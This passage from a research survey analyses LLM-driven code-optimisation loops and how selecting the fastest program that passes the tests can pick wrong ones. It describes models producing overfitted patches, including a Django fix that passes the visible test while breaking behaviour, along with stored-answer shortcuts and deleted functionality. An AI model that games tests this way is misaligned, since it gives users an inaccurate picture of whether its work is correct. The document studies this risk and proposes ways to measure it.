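| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.9 | 34.6 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 36.7 | 41.8 | 6.7 | 5.5 |

The C++ figures are low partly because the compiler had already optimised the original programs. GPT-4 ran on only a tenth of the tasks, so its gain in Python is about five programs and its loss in C++ is about one. Gao and colleagues also report that SBLLM improves efficiency "by up to 209.59%". On their scale 100% means no change, so this is a speedup of up to 2.1 times.

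Part of SBLLM's gain comes from how each method picks its top program. SBLLM ranks its candidates by running them, while the single-step methods rank theirs by the probability the model assigned to the text. Most of this advantage disappears when a task counts as a success if any of five submitted programs succeeds. For GPT-3.5 Turbo in Python, the best single-step prompt then succeeds on 38.3% of tasks and SBLLM on 38.4%. SBLLM's programs were still faster, with an average speedup of 1.82 against 1.65, but SBLLM also had more attempts.

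More attempts alone did not help. When Gao and colleagues removed the selection rule, the retrieved patterns and the step-by-step prompt, the top program from the remaining evolutionary loop succeeded on 25.4% of Python tasks, compared with 27.9% for single-step prompting. The selection rule mattered most, since selecting by speedup alone lowered the full system's success rate from 34.6% to 23.7%. Removing the retrieved "different" pattern raised the Python rate slightly, to 36.0%, but reduced the average speedup in C++.

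With GPT-3.5 Turbo, at least 27.2% of the single-step methods' top Python programs failed the private tests. Gao and colleagues say SBLLM reduced this rate by 17.18%, which leaves about 10% if they mean percentage points. Some of the programs counted as failures also failed the visible tests, so the rate doesn't show how many programs were overfitted to those tests.

In trials of up to five rounds, Python performance kept rising, but C++ performance peaked at the fourth. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to a risk of overfitting the public tests and set the limit at four rounds. A drop in one round is weak evidence for that explanation, because so few C++ programs improved at all that a handful of tasks could account for it.

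### EffiPair: learning from two similar programs

SBLLM shows the model its best candidates, while Hajizadeh and Jana's EffiPair shows the model the pair described earlier, a fast program and a similar slower one. They use a pair because a profile shows where a program spends its time but not what to write instead.

Let C be the candidate pool, and call a program correct if it passes the visible tests. The system selects the fastest correct candidate,

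p⁺ = the correct p in C with the smallest cost e(p).

It then looks among the other correct candidates for those similar to p⁺,

N = all correct q in C, other than p⁺, with sim(p⁺, q) ≥ 0.85,

and takes the slowest of them,

p⁻ = the q in N with the largest cost e(q).

To compute the similarity, the system counts how often each of 132 kinds of syntax-tree element occurs in a program, such as loops, comparisons and assignments. This gives a list of 132 numbers for each program. If A(p) is that list, then

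sim(p, q) = A(p)·A(q) / (|A(p)| |A(q)|),

which is 1 when the two programs use every element in the same proportions. The measure ignores order, so two programs that contain the same elements arranged differently also score 1. The system does exclude exact copies.

The model receives both programs with short summaries of their profiles and has to write a faster one, with correctness as the priority. Hajizadeh and Jana hide the tests from the model to reduce overfitting, but the tests still determine which programs count as correct. If only one candidate passes, the model receives it with a similar program that failed and information about the failure. If none passes, the model receives two failing programs and has to repair them first.

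One example task is to count the attendance records of length n with fewer than two absences and no three late days in a row. One draft tried all 3ⁿ records and hit the 30-second limit. The other two tracked six states, one for each combination of absences so far (0 or 1) and current run of late days (0, 1 or 2). The faster one stored only the current and previous day's counts and took 900 milliseconds. The slower one stored every day's counts and took 1,255 milliseconds. The similarity between these two programs was 0.993. After one round, the model had written out the six updates without inner loops, and the program took 562 milliseconds. After another, it had replaced the lists with six plain variables, and the program took 100 milliseconds.

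One draft stores less than the other, and the last change stores even less. But neither draft contained the changes that saved the most time, so the model may have found them without the pair of drafts.

### How much the pairing contributes

Hajizadeh and Jana tested this on ENAMEL, a benchmark of 142 tasks, with four recent models. The score, eff@1, measures speed relative to an expert's solution, which scores 100. All the refinement methods started from the same three drafts and ran for two rounds.

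| Method | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 65.3 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 62.8 |
| Fastest correct of three drafts | 71.5 | 83.7 | 69.9 | 67.4 |
| Fastest correct of five drafts | 72.6 | 85.2 | 71.6 | 69.1 |
| Refinement, no pair, no profile | 75.1 | 84.8 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Refinement, similar pair, no profile | 78.0 | 88.6 | 71.7 | 70.4 |
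| Refinement, no pair, with profile | 79.1 | 90.1 | 75.2 | 72.8 |
| Refinement, random pair, with profiles | 79.9 | 90.2 | 74.1 | 73.9 |
| EffiPair: similar pair, with profiles | 80.3 | 90.9 | 75.3 | 73.9 |

EffiPair writes three drafts and two revisions, so the fair baseline is the best of five drafts without refinement. EffiPair beats that baseline by 3.8 to 7.6 points, which is good evidence that two revisions based on feedback help more than two additional drafts.

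The evidence for pairing is much weaker. When both prompts included profiles, adding a similar partner program raised scores by 0.2 to 1.2 points over refining one program alone, and choosing the partner by similarity rather than at random raised them by 0.1 to 1.3 points. The reported spread in these scores is 0.2 to 2.1 points, so most of the differences could be noise. Pairing helped two of the models more clearly when the prompt contained no profiles, which suggests that a pair and a profile provide some of the same information.

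EffiPair's pass@1 on ENAMEL was at least 93.9% with all four models. This is weak evidence about overfitting, because the correctness gate uses 16 of the 20 test cases that produce the final score. Picking the fastest correct program from five drafts gave a higher pass@1 than EffiPair with three of the four models.

The candidate pool made a clearer difference. When Hajizadeh and Jana repeated their experiment on EvalPerf without keeping earlier candidates, running times rose again in several rounds, and pass@1 sometimes fell after having improved. The pool preserves the best passing program when a revision is bad, but it also preserves a wrong program that is fast and passes the tests.

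### Little gain on real repositories

Hajizadeh and Jana also tried the method on SWE-Perf, which they describe as a benchmark of 140 tasks from nine widely used Python projects. Each task is based on a developer's past change that made the code faster. The model received the names of the functions the developer had changed and wrote a patch. A gain counted only if a statistical test could distinguish it from normal variation between runs.

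| What the model saw before revising | Tasks | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|
| No revision: fastest correct first patch | 125 | 1.21% |
| A profile of one patch | 125 | 1.19% |
| A pair of patches to the same functions | 125 | 1.24% |
| An earlier version of the function | 107 | 1.16% |
| A similar function from the project | 79 | 0.85% |
| A past speed improvement found by text search | 125 | 1.17% |

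Pairing therefore added 0.03 percentage points to the model's result without revision. The rows with fewer tasks are not directly comparable with the others, but there is no sign of a benefit in any of them. A version that discarded earlier candidates achieved only 0.76% on 120 tasks, so even here the pool helped mainly by preserving a good first patch.

The measurements also have limits. Before the experiment, Hajizadeh and Jana ran each developer's own patch three times. On eight tasks, the patch showed no gain in any run, although the benchmark records gains of 2.9% to 20.8% for those tasks. They excluded these eight tasks and seven others. The result is still a useful correction to the function-level scores, where the same method gained several points on every model.

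### From AlphaEvolve to Controlled Self-Evolution and CodeEvolve

EffiPair and SBLLM stop after a few rounds, but other systems run evolutionary searches for much longer. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira et al., 2025) describes AlphaEvolve as able to evolve entire codebases and lists GPU kernels and data-centre operations among its applications. Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so other researchers compare their systems with its published results or with OpenEvolve, an open reimplementation.

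Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Self-Evolution for Algorithmic Code Optimization*, adapted the approach to a budget of 30 candidates per task. The model first sketches five different strategies, such as a greedy method and dynamic programming, and turns each into a program. Each later round produces one new program. In odd rounds the model identifies the weakest component of a program and rewrites only that, and in even rounds it combines components of two programs. The prompt also contains notes on what helped and what failed in the current task and earlier ones.

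The score of a candidate depends on A, its memory use added up over its running time. A passing candidate has fitness

F = 1 / (A + 0.001),

and a failing one has fitness 0. The chance that a candidate becomes a parent, meaning that the next program builds on it, is its fitness divided by the total fitness of the pool. Suppose four passing candidates have A = 100 and a fifth has A = 10. The fifth then becomes the parent about 71% of the time. If it is cheap because it skips a case that no test contains, most of the next candidates will start from that error.

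Hu and colleagues tested the system on EffiBench-X, a set of 623 contest problems with 100 test cases each. With GPT-5 in Python, the average ratio of the human solution's running time to the program's rose from 60.2% for a single attempt to 65.5% with the system. OpenEvolve reached 63.3% with the same budget. The comparison covers only tasks that the model had already solved in one attempt, and the paper does not describe separate tests for the final program. The results therefore measure the speed of programs that pass the tests and don't show whether the search kept them correct.

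Few of the 30 rounds produced a new best program. Controlled Self-Evolution improved on its previous best an average of 1.8 times per task and produced its final program around round 12. OpenEvolve averaged 0.9 improvements per task and produced its final program around round 7.

CodeEvolve searches on a larger scale. It divides its candidates among islands, separate populations that develop independently and occasionally copy good programs to their neighbours. An island never sends out its very best program, which helps to keep the populations different. Within an island, the chance of becoming a parent depends on rank:

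Pr(S) = (1 / rank of S) / (sum of 1 / rank over all candidates).

With four candidates, the probabilities of being chosen as the parent are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%, from best to worst. Unlike Hu and colleagues' rule, this one depends only on rank, so a program that is ten times better than the next gets the same weight as one that is slightly better. The model sees the parent, three to five of its ancestors and two or three other programs as inspiration. In some rounds, the system instead picks the parent at random and has another model rewrite the instructions. It also keeps an archive that sorts programs into types by score and running time and stores the best program of each type.

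Assumpção and colleagues report that CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine mathematical problems, such as fitting 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. A run on that problem with ten islands and a smaller open model cost about $6. These results provide little evidence about overfitting to tests, because software can check directly whether the circles overlap and the program has no other inputs to handle.

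### Retrieval-augmented search

Anupam, Shypula and Bastani (2025), in *LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search*, search for faster versions of existing programs. At each step, their system retrieves eight pairs of slow and fast programs from a training set and uses each pair to write one candidate. It then moves to the fastest candidate that passes the tests, or keeps the current program if none passes. The system takes four steps, for 32 candidates in total.

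To find relevant pairs, the system has a model describe each slow program's algorithm in one sentence, then looks for similar descriptions instead of comparing the code directly. Two programs can then match even if their code is very different.

On 973 C++ programs, with GPT-4o and 32 candidates for every method, the average speedups were as follows:

| Method | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| Request for a faster program, no examples | 2.31 |
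| Examples found by comparing code, no search | 4.43 |
| Examples found by comparing code, with search | 5.84 |
| Examples found by description, with search | 8.03 |
| Fastest version by the original human author | 3.63 |

Because the number of candidates is the same throughout, the rise from 4.43 to 5.84 is evidence that searching in steps works better than drawing all 32 at once. The further rise to 8.03 may have two causes. The full system uses a different example for each of the eight candidates, while the version that compares code puts the same four examples into every prompt.

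Anupam and colleagues found that if their search had chosen the fastest candidate at each step without checking its output, it would have picked an incorrect program for only 5 of the 973 tasks. The correctness check therefore rarely changed the choice. But "incorrect" here means failing the tests used in that check, so this result does not measure how many of the chosen programs are wrong on other inputs.

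As a second check, beyond the tests, Anupam and colleagues ran a bounded model checker on ten programs written by DeepSeek 3.2. This software looks for any input, up to a set size, on which two programs behave differently. It found eight of the ten equivalent to the originals, and the team attributed the other two results to minor differences such as extra line breaks. This is stronger evidence than passing more tests, but the ten came from programs that the checker could handle and that the team had rewritten by hand for it.

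### MaxCode: predicting which candidate will lead furthest

All of these searches judge a candidate by how well it runs now, which can be misleading. An empty program and a nearly finished one with a missing bracket both fail every test, even though the second is close to being useful.

Ou, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *MaxCode*, address this by treating the search as a problem in which only the best result matters. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards along a path. Rewards of 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 then beat 1.2, 0.9 and 2.0, by 4.2 to 4.1. For a user who will keep only the fastest program, the second path is better. MaxCode therefore values a state s as

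V(s, u) = the expected value of max(u, G),

where u is the best reward so far and G is the best reward that the search will still find from s.

In each of eight rounds, the model writes eight candidates, and the search continues from the fastest correct one. Ou and colleagues took this procedure from an earlier system, CUDA-LLM. They added to the prompt a second model's comments on each program's errors and bottlenecks, along with earlier attempts and the best result so far. The next table gives the median across tasks of the largest speedup found.

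| Method | GPU kernels, single operations | GPU kernels, short sequences | C++ contest programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 independent candidates | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.32 |
| CUDA-LLM search | 2.49 | 1.45 | 1.42 |
| CUDA-LLM search with MaxCode's prompts | 3.17 | 1.61 | 1.74 |

Ou and colleagues then trained a small model to predict V from the records of earlier searches, so the system could continue from the most promising candidates. On a subset of the tasks, adding this predictor lowered the median speedup from 3.24 to 2.44 on single-operation kernels and from 1.72 to 1.62 on C++ programs, but raised it from 1.22 to 1.24 on the remaining kernels. When they ranked the two versions task by task, the one with the predictor did better on two of the three sets. They suggest that the predictor's training data may be part of the problem, because it came from searches that revised one program at a time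 without selecting among several. MaxCode's gains therefore come mainly from the richer prompts, and the predictor's value remains unproven.

### How many candidates compete on the same tests

The methods differ greatly in how many programs they compare for one task. SBLLM compares 25 in total, if it starts with five programs and generates five new ones in each of four rounds.

| Method | Candidates per task | What decides whether a candidate passes | Separate scoring tests |
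|---|---|---|---|
| EffiPair | 5 | 3.9 tests on EvalPerf | 285 on EvalPerf, including the visible ones |
| SBLLM | up to 25 | 2.8 tests | 95.9 |
| Controlled Self-Evolution | 30 | 100 tests | none described |
| Retrieval-augmented search | 32 | the benchmark's tests | none described |
| MaxCode | 64 | the benchmark's tests | none described |
| CodeEvolve, default settings | about 1,000 to 2,500 | a scoring program for each problem | none described for the mathematical problems |

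Each additional candidate is another chance for a wrong program to pass the tests, but the candidates are not independent, because later ones reuse code from earlier ones. In retrieval-augmented search and MaxCode, every new candidate builds on the fastest passing program from the previous round. If that program contains an error that the visible tests miss, all the candidates in the next round start from the faulty code.

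## How choosing the fastest passing program can select a wrong one

The chance that a loop submits a wrong program depends on the visible tests and on how the loop chooses among the candidates that pass them. The simplest rule is to draw candidates until one passes and submit it, regardless of its speed.

### Drawing until a candidate passes

Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct and f the chance that a wrong candidate passes the visible tests. Assume that correct candidates always pass and that the draws are independent. A draw is then correct with probability p, and wrong but passing with probability (1 − p)f. The loop throws away everything else, so the program it submits is correct with probability

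p / (p + (1 − p)f).

The number of draws does not appear in this formula. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, conclude that imperfect tests put a ceiling on what repeated drawing can achieve. More draws make it likelier that something passes, but a passing program is no more trustworthy than before. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact curve. If s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that a candidate passes, then N draws yield a correct submission with probability

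(p / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

which rises towards p/s and never exceeds it.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling by using HumanEval's original tests as the visible tests and a much larger suite, HumanEval+, as the held-out tests. Weaker models had lower ceilings. Some had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate, so they could not match that rate no matter how many programs they sampled.

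The ceiling is fixed for one task, but over a mixed set of tasks the share of wrong submissions grows with the number of draws. Easy tasks finish early, so later draws go mostly to hard tasks, where wrong programs are common. Stroebl and colleagues built a small model of this with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. It assumes that 58% of tasks are easy, that each draw is correct 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% on the others, and that the tests reject 75% of wrong programs. The first program to pass is then wrong 16% of the time if it comes on the first draw, 42% on the second, and 58% on the third. In their experiments, when the penalty for a wrong submission was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free.

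The value of f depends on the model as well as the tests. Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and therefore harder to catch. But it writes few of them, so this result is consistent with the finding that weaker models have lower ceilings. For example, if the weak model is correct 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

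### Drawing many candidates and keeping the fastest

A loop that optimises for speed instead draws N candidates and submits the fastest one that passes. Take some made-up figures:

- 60% of candidates fail a visible test.
- 38% are correct and have a speedup of 1.5.
- 2% pass but are wrong, and have a speedup of 3 because they skip some of the work.

If the loop submitted the first passing program, it would be wrong 2 times in 40, or 5% of the time, for any number of draws. Under the new rule, a single wrong candidate that passes is enough, because it is faster than every correct one. The loop avoids it only if all N draws miss the 2%, so the winner is wrong with probability

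1 − 0.98^N.

This is 18% for 10 candidates and 87% for 100.

When the number of candidates increases from 10 to 100, the average speedup on the visible tests rises from 1.77 to 2.80. But if a wrong program counts as a speedup of 1, as in Shypula and colleagues' scoring, the average falls from 1.41 to 1.07. Someone who saw only the visible results would conclude that the longer search had worked better.

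Now change one figure. Of the 38% that are correct, let 1 percentage point use a better algorithm with a speedup of 10. A wrong program wins only if the loop draws at least one of the wrong candidates and none of these very fast ones. The chance of drawing no very fast program is 0.99^N, and the chance of drawing neither kind is 0.97^N, so the risk is

0.99^N − 0.97^N.

| Candidates | Winner is wrong, best correct speedup 1.5 | Winner is wrong, best correct speedup 10 |
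|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 100 | 87% | 32% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 0.7% |

The better algorithm hardly matters for the first ten candidates, because the loop has probably not found it yet. The risk of selecting a wrong program peaks at about 39%, near 54 candidates, and then falls, so a moderately long search can be riskier than a short or very long one.

More generally, let w be the chance of drawing a shortcut, meaning a wrong program that passes and is faster than the ordinary correct ones, and let b be the chance of drawing a correct program that is faster than every shortcut. The winner of N draws is wrong with probability (1 − b)^N − (1 − b − w)^N. As N grows, this tends to 0 if b is above zero and to 1 if b is zero. So whether a long search overfits depends on whether the fastest shortcut is faster than the fastest correct program the search can find. Sometimes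 no correct program is faster than the shortcut, as when the shortcut is a binary search on long unsorted lists, and then b is zero however good the model is.

Iyengar has a formula that covers any mix of speeds. It was meant for systems that submit the answer with the highest score from a checker, but it needs only an ordering, so speed can take the place of the score. Sort the candidates into bins from slowest to fastest, with all failing candidates in the bottom bin. Let r_b be the chance that a candidate lands in bin b, c_b the chance that it lands there and is correct, and R_b the chance that it lands in bin b or a lower one. The submission is correct with probability

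the sum over all bins of (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) × c_b / r_b.

The bracketed term is the chance that the best of N candidates falls in bin b, and the fraction is the share of programs in that bin that are correct. As N grows, the best candidate almost always comes from the top bin, so only that bin's share of correct programs matters. A long search therefore selects from the fastest passing programs, and a test suite may be unreliable for these even if it is reliable for typical ones.

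Choosing the fastest program can also help exclude wrong ones. If the 2% of wrong programs had a speedup of only 1.2, the loop would select one only when it found no correct program, and with 10 candidates the risk of that would be 0.2%. Stroebl and colleagues give an example of a slow "wrong" program, which passed HumanEval's small tests and then ran out of time on larger inputs. A search for speed would tend to discard it. Iyengar found that picking the top-scoring answer can work well or badly, depending on the problems. On a set of mathematics problems it was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers chosen by language-model judges. On a set of science questions it was right only about 43% of the time, worse than a single call to a judge.

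A stronger model does not necessarily lower the risk either. In the illustration, 1.4% of Vicuna-7B's candidates are wrong but pass, compared with 3.1% of GPT-4o's. If all of these were faster than any correct program, the loop would be more likely to select a wrong program with GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o's first passing program is much more likely to be correct. A stronger model may also find faster correct programs, which would raise b.

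All these calculations assume exact timings. Noise in the measurements can put the wrong candidate first even when every candidate is correct.

### Earlier evidence from searches without a language model

*Software Improvement with Gin* (Petke and Brownlee, 2019) describes a search for faster code that kept a wrong program. The tool, Gin, makes random edits to Java code, such as deleting a statement or swapping two, and keeps versions that pass the tests and run faster. Petke and Brownlee applied it to one method of Gson, a widely used library that converts Java objects to the text format JSON. A version counted as correct if it passed the 78 tests that a profiler had linked to this method.

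The search found 56 patches that seemed to help. The best one made the code 19% faster by deleting one line, a call that adds the converters for dates. When Petke and Brownlee ran the project's full suite of 1,050 tests, several failed. They repeated the search, requiring patches to pass 585 tests, and the best patch was 24% faster and passed the full suite. It swapped two lines that work on the same list. Petke and Brownlee doubted that the result was what the developers intended and thought the gain might be noise.

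Deleting code is the simplest shortcut, since deleted code takes no time to run. It is common even where speed is not a goal. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the published results of three bug-repair tools. The overwhelming majority of the patches were wrong and had the same effect as deleting functionality. One tool, GenProg, had reportedly fixed 55 bugs, but its patches passed the tests for only 18 of them and were correct for only 2.

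Selecting programs by the tests they pass is enough to produce overfitted ones, even when the tool generating them cannot read the tests. The experiment by Smith and colleagues on student programs, mentioned at the start, shows this with two such tools. GenProg recombines and mutates patches, guided by how many tests each one passes, while TrpAutoRepair tries single edits at random. The median patch from each tool passed every test used to build it but only 75% of the held-out tests.

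One of the student programs had to return the median of three numbers. It passed five of the six tests used to guide the repair. GenProg's patch made it pass all six by adding, in effect, a rule that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. This condition holds in only one of the six tests, where the input is 2, 0, 1 and the third number is the median. On 6, 2, 8, the patched program returns 8 instead of 6. The patch increased the number of failures on the seven held-out tests from one to two.

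The median patch failed 25% of held-out tests, but some of those tests were probably failing before the repair. Comparing each program before and after repair separates old errors from new ones. Smith and colleagues found that when a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was at least as likely to break held-out behaviour as to fix it. These programs had few errors left to fix and a lot of working behaviour that a change could break. The same is true of a working program that a loop speeds up.

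Patches built on the instructor's tests did much better on held-out tests than patches built on automatically generated tests, even though the generated suite exercised every branch of a reference solution. Lim, Guizzo and Petke (2020) also found that hand-written tests led to significantly less overfitting when the aim was speed. They generated and tested 420,000 patches to ten small Java programs, nine of which were sorting programs. Le, Thung and colleagues found overfitting even in repair tools that derive their patches by analysing the program's logic instead of trying edits and testing them.

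### When the model can read the tests

Language-model loops add a second way of fitting the tests. The model can learn something about the tests from an error message or an expected output and use it when writing the next candidate. The candidates are then no longer independent draws, and the chance of a shortcut can change from round to round. The first worked example used a constant 2% chance. If feedback raised it to 10% for the last five of ten candidates, the risk of a wrong winner would rise from 18% to 47%.

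Feedback can also lower the risk. If the feedback includes a crash on an empty list, the model may add the missing check, and the program will then handle every empty list correctly, not only the one in the test. But the model could instead add a special case that only makes that test pass.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026), which reports the experiment on real Python bugs described earlier, gives an example from the web framework Django. Django's administration pages displayed JSON data with single quotation marks where JSON requires double ones. The visible test checked one small dictionary. After seeing this test fail, the model wrote a patch that converts the value to JSON and, if the conversion fails, displays the placeholder for an empty field. The patch passes the visible test but fails the held-out test, which includes a value that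 can't be converted. The page should show that value as it is, but the patch displays the placeholder instead.

Ahmed and colleagues ran the loop again to find out whether reading the tests was the cause. This time they told the model only whether the test had passed, without hints such as the line where the error occurred. The table covers only the cases where the first attempt had failed the visible test.

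| Model | Information in the loop | Revised patches that passed the visible test | Of these, failed held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | test and hints | 22 | 14 (64%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | pass or fail only | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| GPT-4o | test and hints | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| GPT-4o | pass or fail only | 16 | 11 (69%) |

When the models had less information, fewer patches passed the visible test, but the share of passing patches that were overfitted fell for one model and rose for the other. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that hiding the tests does not eliminate overfitting, which is consistent with the results from tools that could not read tests at all. The students in Smith and colleagues' study also overfitted, though they knew only how many tests they passed.

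### Dropped cases, specialised code and stored answers

Overfitted programs differ in how much of the task they still perform:

- A program with a dropped edge case works on ordinary inputs and fails on a rare one. Stroebl and colleagues found a solution that failed on empty input, which the original tests did not include.
- Specialised code relies on a property that all the visible inputs share. The binary search relies on sorted lists. Another solution in Stroebl and colleagues' sample had to pick out the positive numbers in a list and turned decimals into whole numbers on the way, which did no harm while every test used whole numbers.
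- A program with stored answers checks whether the input is one of the test inputs and returns the output saved for it. It does none of the task.

Dropped cases and specialised code differ in degree, by how many valid inputs fail, but the difference affects what a held-out suite can detect. A program that stores answers fails almost any new test. Specialised code, like the binary search, passes any held-out suite whose inputs share the same property. A program that drops an edge case may fail one test in several hundred, which barely lowers the average share of tests passed, although the whole program counts as wrong under pass@1.

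Dropped edge cases and hardcoded test answers also tend to have different causes. People and models forget edge cases even without a loop, so a dropped case is weak evidence of where the error came from. A model is very unlikely to write the right answers to specific tests by chance, so it must have seen them in the prompt or its training data, or deduced them from the feedback.

Stored answers are also especially dangerous in a long search, because looking up an answer is usually faster than computing it. In the second worked example, a search over 500 candidates had only a 0.7% risk of selecting a wrong program. Suppose one candidate in a thousand now stores the answers instead of failing the tests, and has a speedup of 1,000. The risk at 500 candidates rises to 40%, and it keeps rising as the search continues, because the fastest programs are now wrong.

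### Telling the effect of iteration from ordinary error

Scoring programs before and after a loop separates new errors from old ones, but it does not show which part of the loop caused the new ones. Finding that out requires changing one part of the process at a time while keeping the model, tasks, number of candidates and visible tests the same. Three comparisons would provide most of the answer.

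| Baseline | Compared with | More held-out failures than the baseline would point to |
|---|---|---|
| A random passing program from N independent drafts | The fastest passing program from the same drafts | choosing for speed |
| The fastest passing program from N independent drafts | The fastest passing program from N candidates written in rounds with feedback | revising on feedback |
| A loop that gets new visible tests every round | The same loop with the same tests every round | reusing the tests |

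The middle comparison isolates the effect of iteration. A loop with 100 candidates might do worse than a single draft merely because it had 100 chances to find a shortcut, but 100 independent drafts would have had just as many. The last comparison shows whether the harm comes from revising at all or from revising against one fixed set of tests.

The result should cover every task, including those where no program passed. It should also count repaired and broken programs separately, because a loop that repairs ten programs and breaks ten has the same pass@1 as one that does nothing.

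Ahmed and colleagues come fairly close to this design because they scored the same bugs before and after revision. With Claude, eight of the 22 revised patches that passed the visible test were correct, but the net gain was only five, because one of the eight had already been correct and revision broke two other patches that had been correct. The experiment had no comparison group with an equal number of independent drafts, so it cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts. It also tested a repair loop, which did not select programs for speed.

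## When a speedup holds only on the inputs that were timed

Held-out correctness tests cannot catch a program that is always correct but faster only on the inputs that the loop timed, such as the linear search that starts from the last element. A measured speedup can mislead either because the timed inputs differ from those the program will receive in use or because the measured difference is noise.

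### Small inputs

Suppose the original program takes 20 n log₂ n steps on an input of size n, and a candidate takes n² steps. Two sorting methods can differ this way when one has more overhead but scales better.

| Input size n | Original, steps | Candidate, steps | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,644 | 2,500 | 2.3 |
| 143 | 20,477 | 20,449 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 199,316 | 1,000,000 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 33 million | 10 billion | 0.003 |

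A loop whose test inputs have 50 elements would accept the candidate as 2.3 times faster, although the candidate is about 300 times slower on 100,000 elements. If the loop had started from the quadratic program, it would have rejected the better algorithm for the same reason. More precise timing would not help, since the quadratic program really is faster at n = 50.

Correctness tests are mostly small because they are meant to cover unusual cases, and a short list usually does that as well as a long one. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how often such tests show a difference in speed, using 1,538 tasks from EffiBench, Mercury, EvalPerf and ENAMEL, the benchmarks behind many of the results described so far. Each task comes with a standard solution and another that the benchmark presents as faster. The team ran both 30 times on the supplied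 tests and compared the timings with a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one set of values tends to be lower than another. The supposedly faster solution was significantly faster in only 94 tasks, or 6.1%.

Two of the researchers then read the code for 308 of the other tasks. In 99 of them, the "faster" solution contained no meaningful improvement, and in 15 of those the two programs were identical. In the other 209, the faster solution had a better algorithm or data structure, but the test inputs were too small to show the difference. For example, one ENAMEL task is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For a list of n numbers, the standard solution tries every triple, which takes time proportional to n³, and the faster one takes time proportional to n². The longest list in the tests has six numbers, so the standard solution never has to try more than 20 triples.

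The 6.1% partly reflects weak reference solutions. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the programs meant to be faster for EffiBench, which supplies 1,000 of the tasks, and the team counted a program that failed or timed out as not faster. But when language models wrote larger tests meant to strain the programs, a significant difference appeared in about a quarter of the 1,345 tasks where the original tests had shown none and an improvement was still possible. Among the 209 tasks with a confirmed improvement, the new tests showed it in only 45% or 49%, depending on which model wrote them.

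The choice of tests also affects comparisons between models. With the original tests, programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 were significantly faster than the standard solution on 150 tasks, and programs by Gemini 2.5 Flash on 80. With larger tests written by DeepSeek-V3.1, the counts were 680 and 274.

### Inputs that are slow for a particular program

The order and values of an input can affect running time as well as its size. Some versions of quicksort take time proportional to n² on a list in reverse order but only n log n on a shuffled list of the same length. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency*, give an example where the input is always three numbers, a, b and c. The task is to decide whether a·x + b·y = c has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. One program tries up to 10,000 values each for x and y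 and stops when it finds a solution, so it can run much longer when there is none, as with a = 2, b = 4 and c = 9,999.

Their system, WEDGE, looks for such inputs as follows:

1. It runs a correct program on existing tests and picks two similar inputs, one of which takes far more instructions than the other.
2. A language model compares how often each line ran and writes conditions that should hold when the program is slow, such as "this list is in reverse order".
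3. The model inserts these conditions into the program as extra branches.
4. A fuzzer, software that repeatedly alters inputs and keeps those that reach new branches, searches for inputs that meet the conditions.
5. The system discards inputs that look invalid, including any on which accepted solutions disagree, and keeps the slowest.

A model can describe a slow state inside a program more easily than it can work out which input leads there, so WEDGE uses the fuzzer to search for the input. The resulting inputs made programs 363 times slower on average than the original tests did, but the median slowdown was only 1.65 times, compared with 1.63 for a method that mainly increases input size. WEDGE's advantage therefore comes from a minority of programs with a severe weakness, and larger inputs do about as well for a typical program.

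Yang and colleagues also gave these inputs to EffiLearner, the loop that shows the model a line-by-line profile. They used it to revise 280 slow Python programs, with a profile from the ordinary tests, a profile from the new inputs, or no profile. The table gives the average reduction.

| Profile in the prompt | Time, GPT-4o | Time, DeepSeek-V3 | Instructions, GPT-4o | Instructions, DeepSeek-V3 |
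|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 6.8% | 31.4% | 20.5% |
| From ordinary tests | 22.6% | 12.3% | 39.9% | 35.0% |
| From stress inputs | 26.5% | 19.0% | 49.3% | 40.3% |

The stress inputs helped both models, but the remaining running time fell by only about 5% for GPT-4o and 8% for DeepSeek-V3. Yang and colleagues describe the gain for GPT-4o as running "17% faster", but that figure compares the two reductions in running time, 26.5% and 22.6%.

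Stress inputs can also change which optimiser looks best. Yang and colleagues re-scored three models that Shypula and colleagues had trained to speed up C++ programs. Measured by instruction count, the model trained on the full data set had the lowest average speedup of the three on the ordinary tests (1.21) and the highest on the stress inputs (3.01). However, WEDGE needs an hour of fuzzing and several model calls for each program, and it produced tests for only 207 of the 300 problems attempted.

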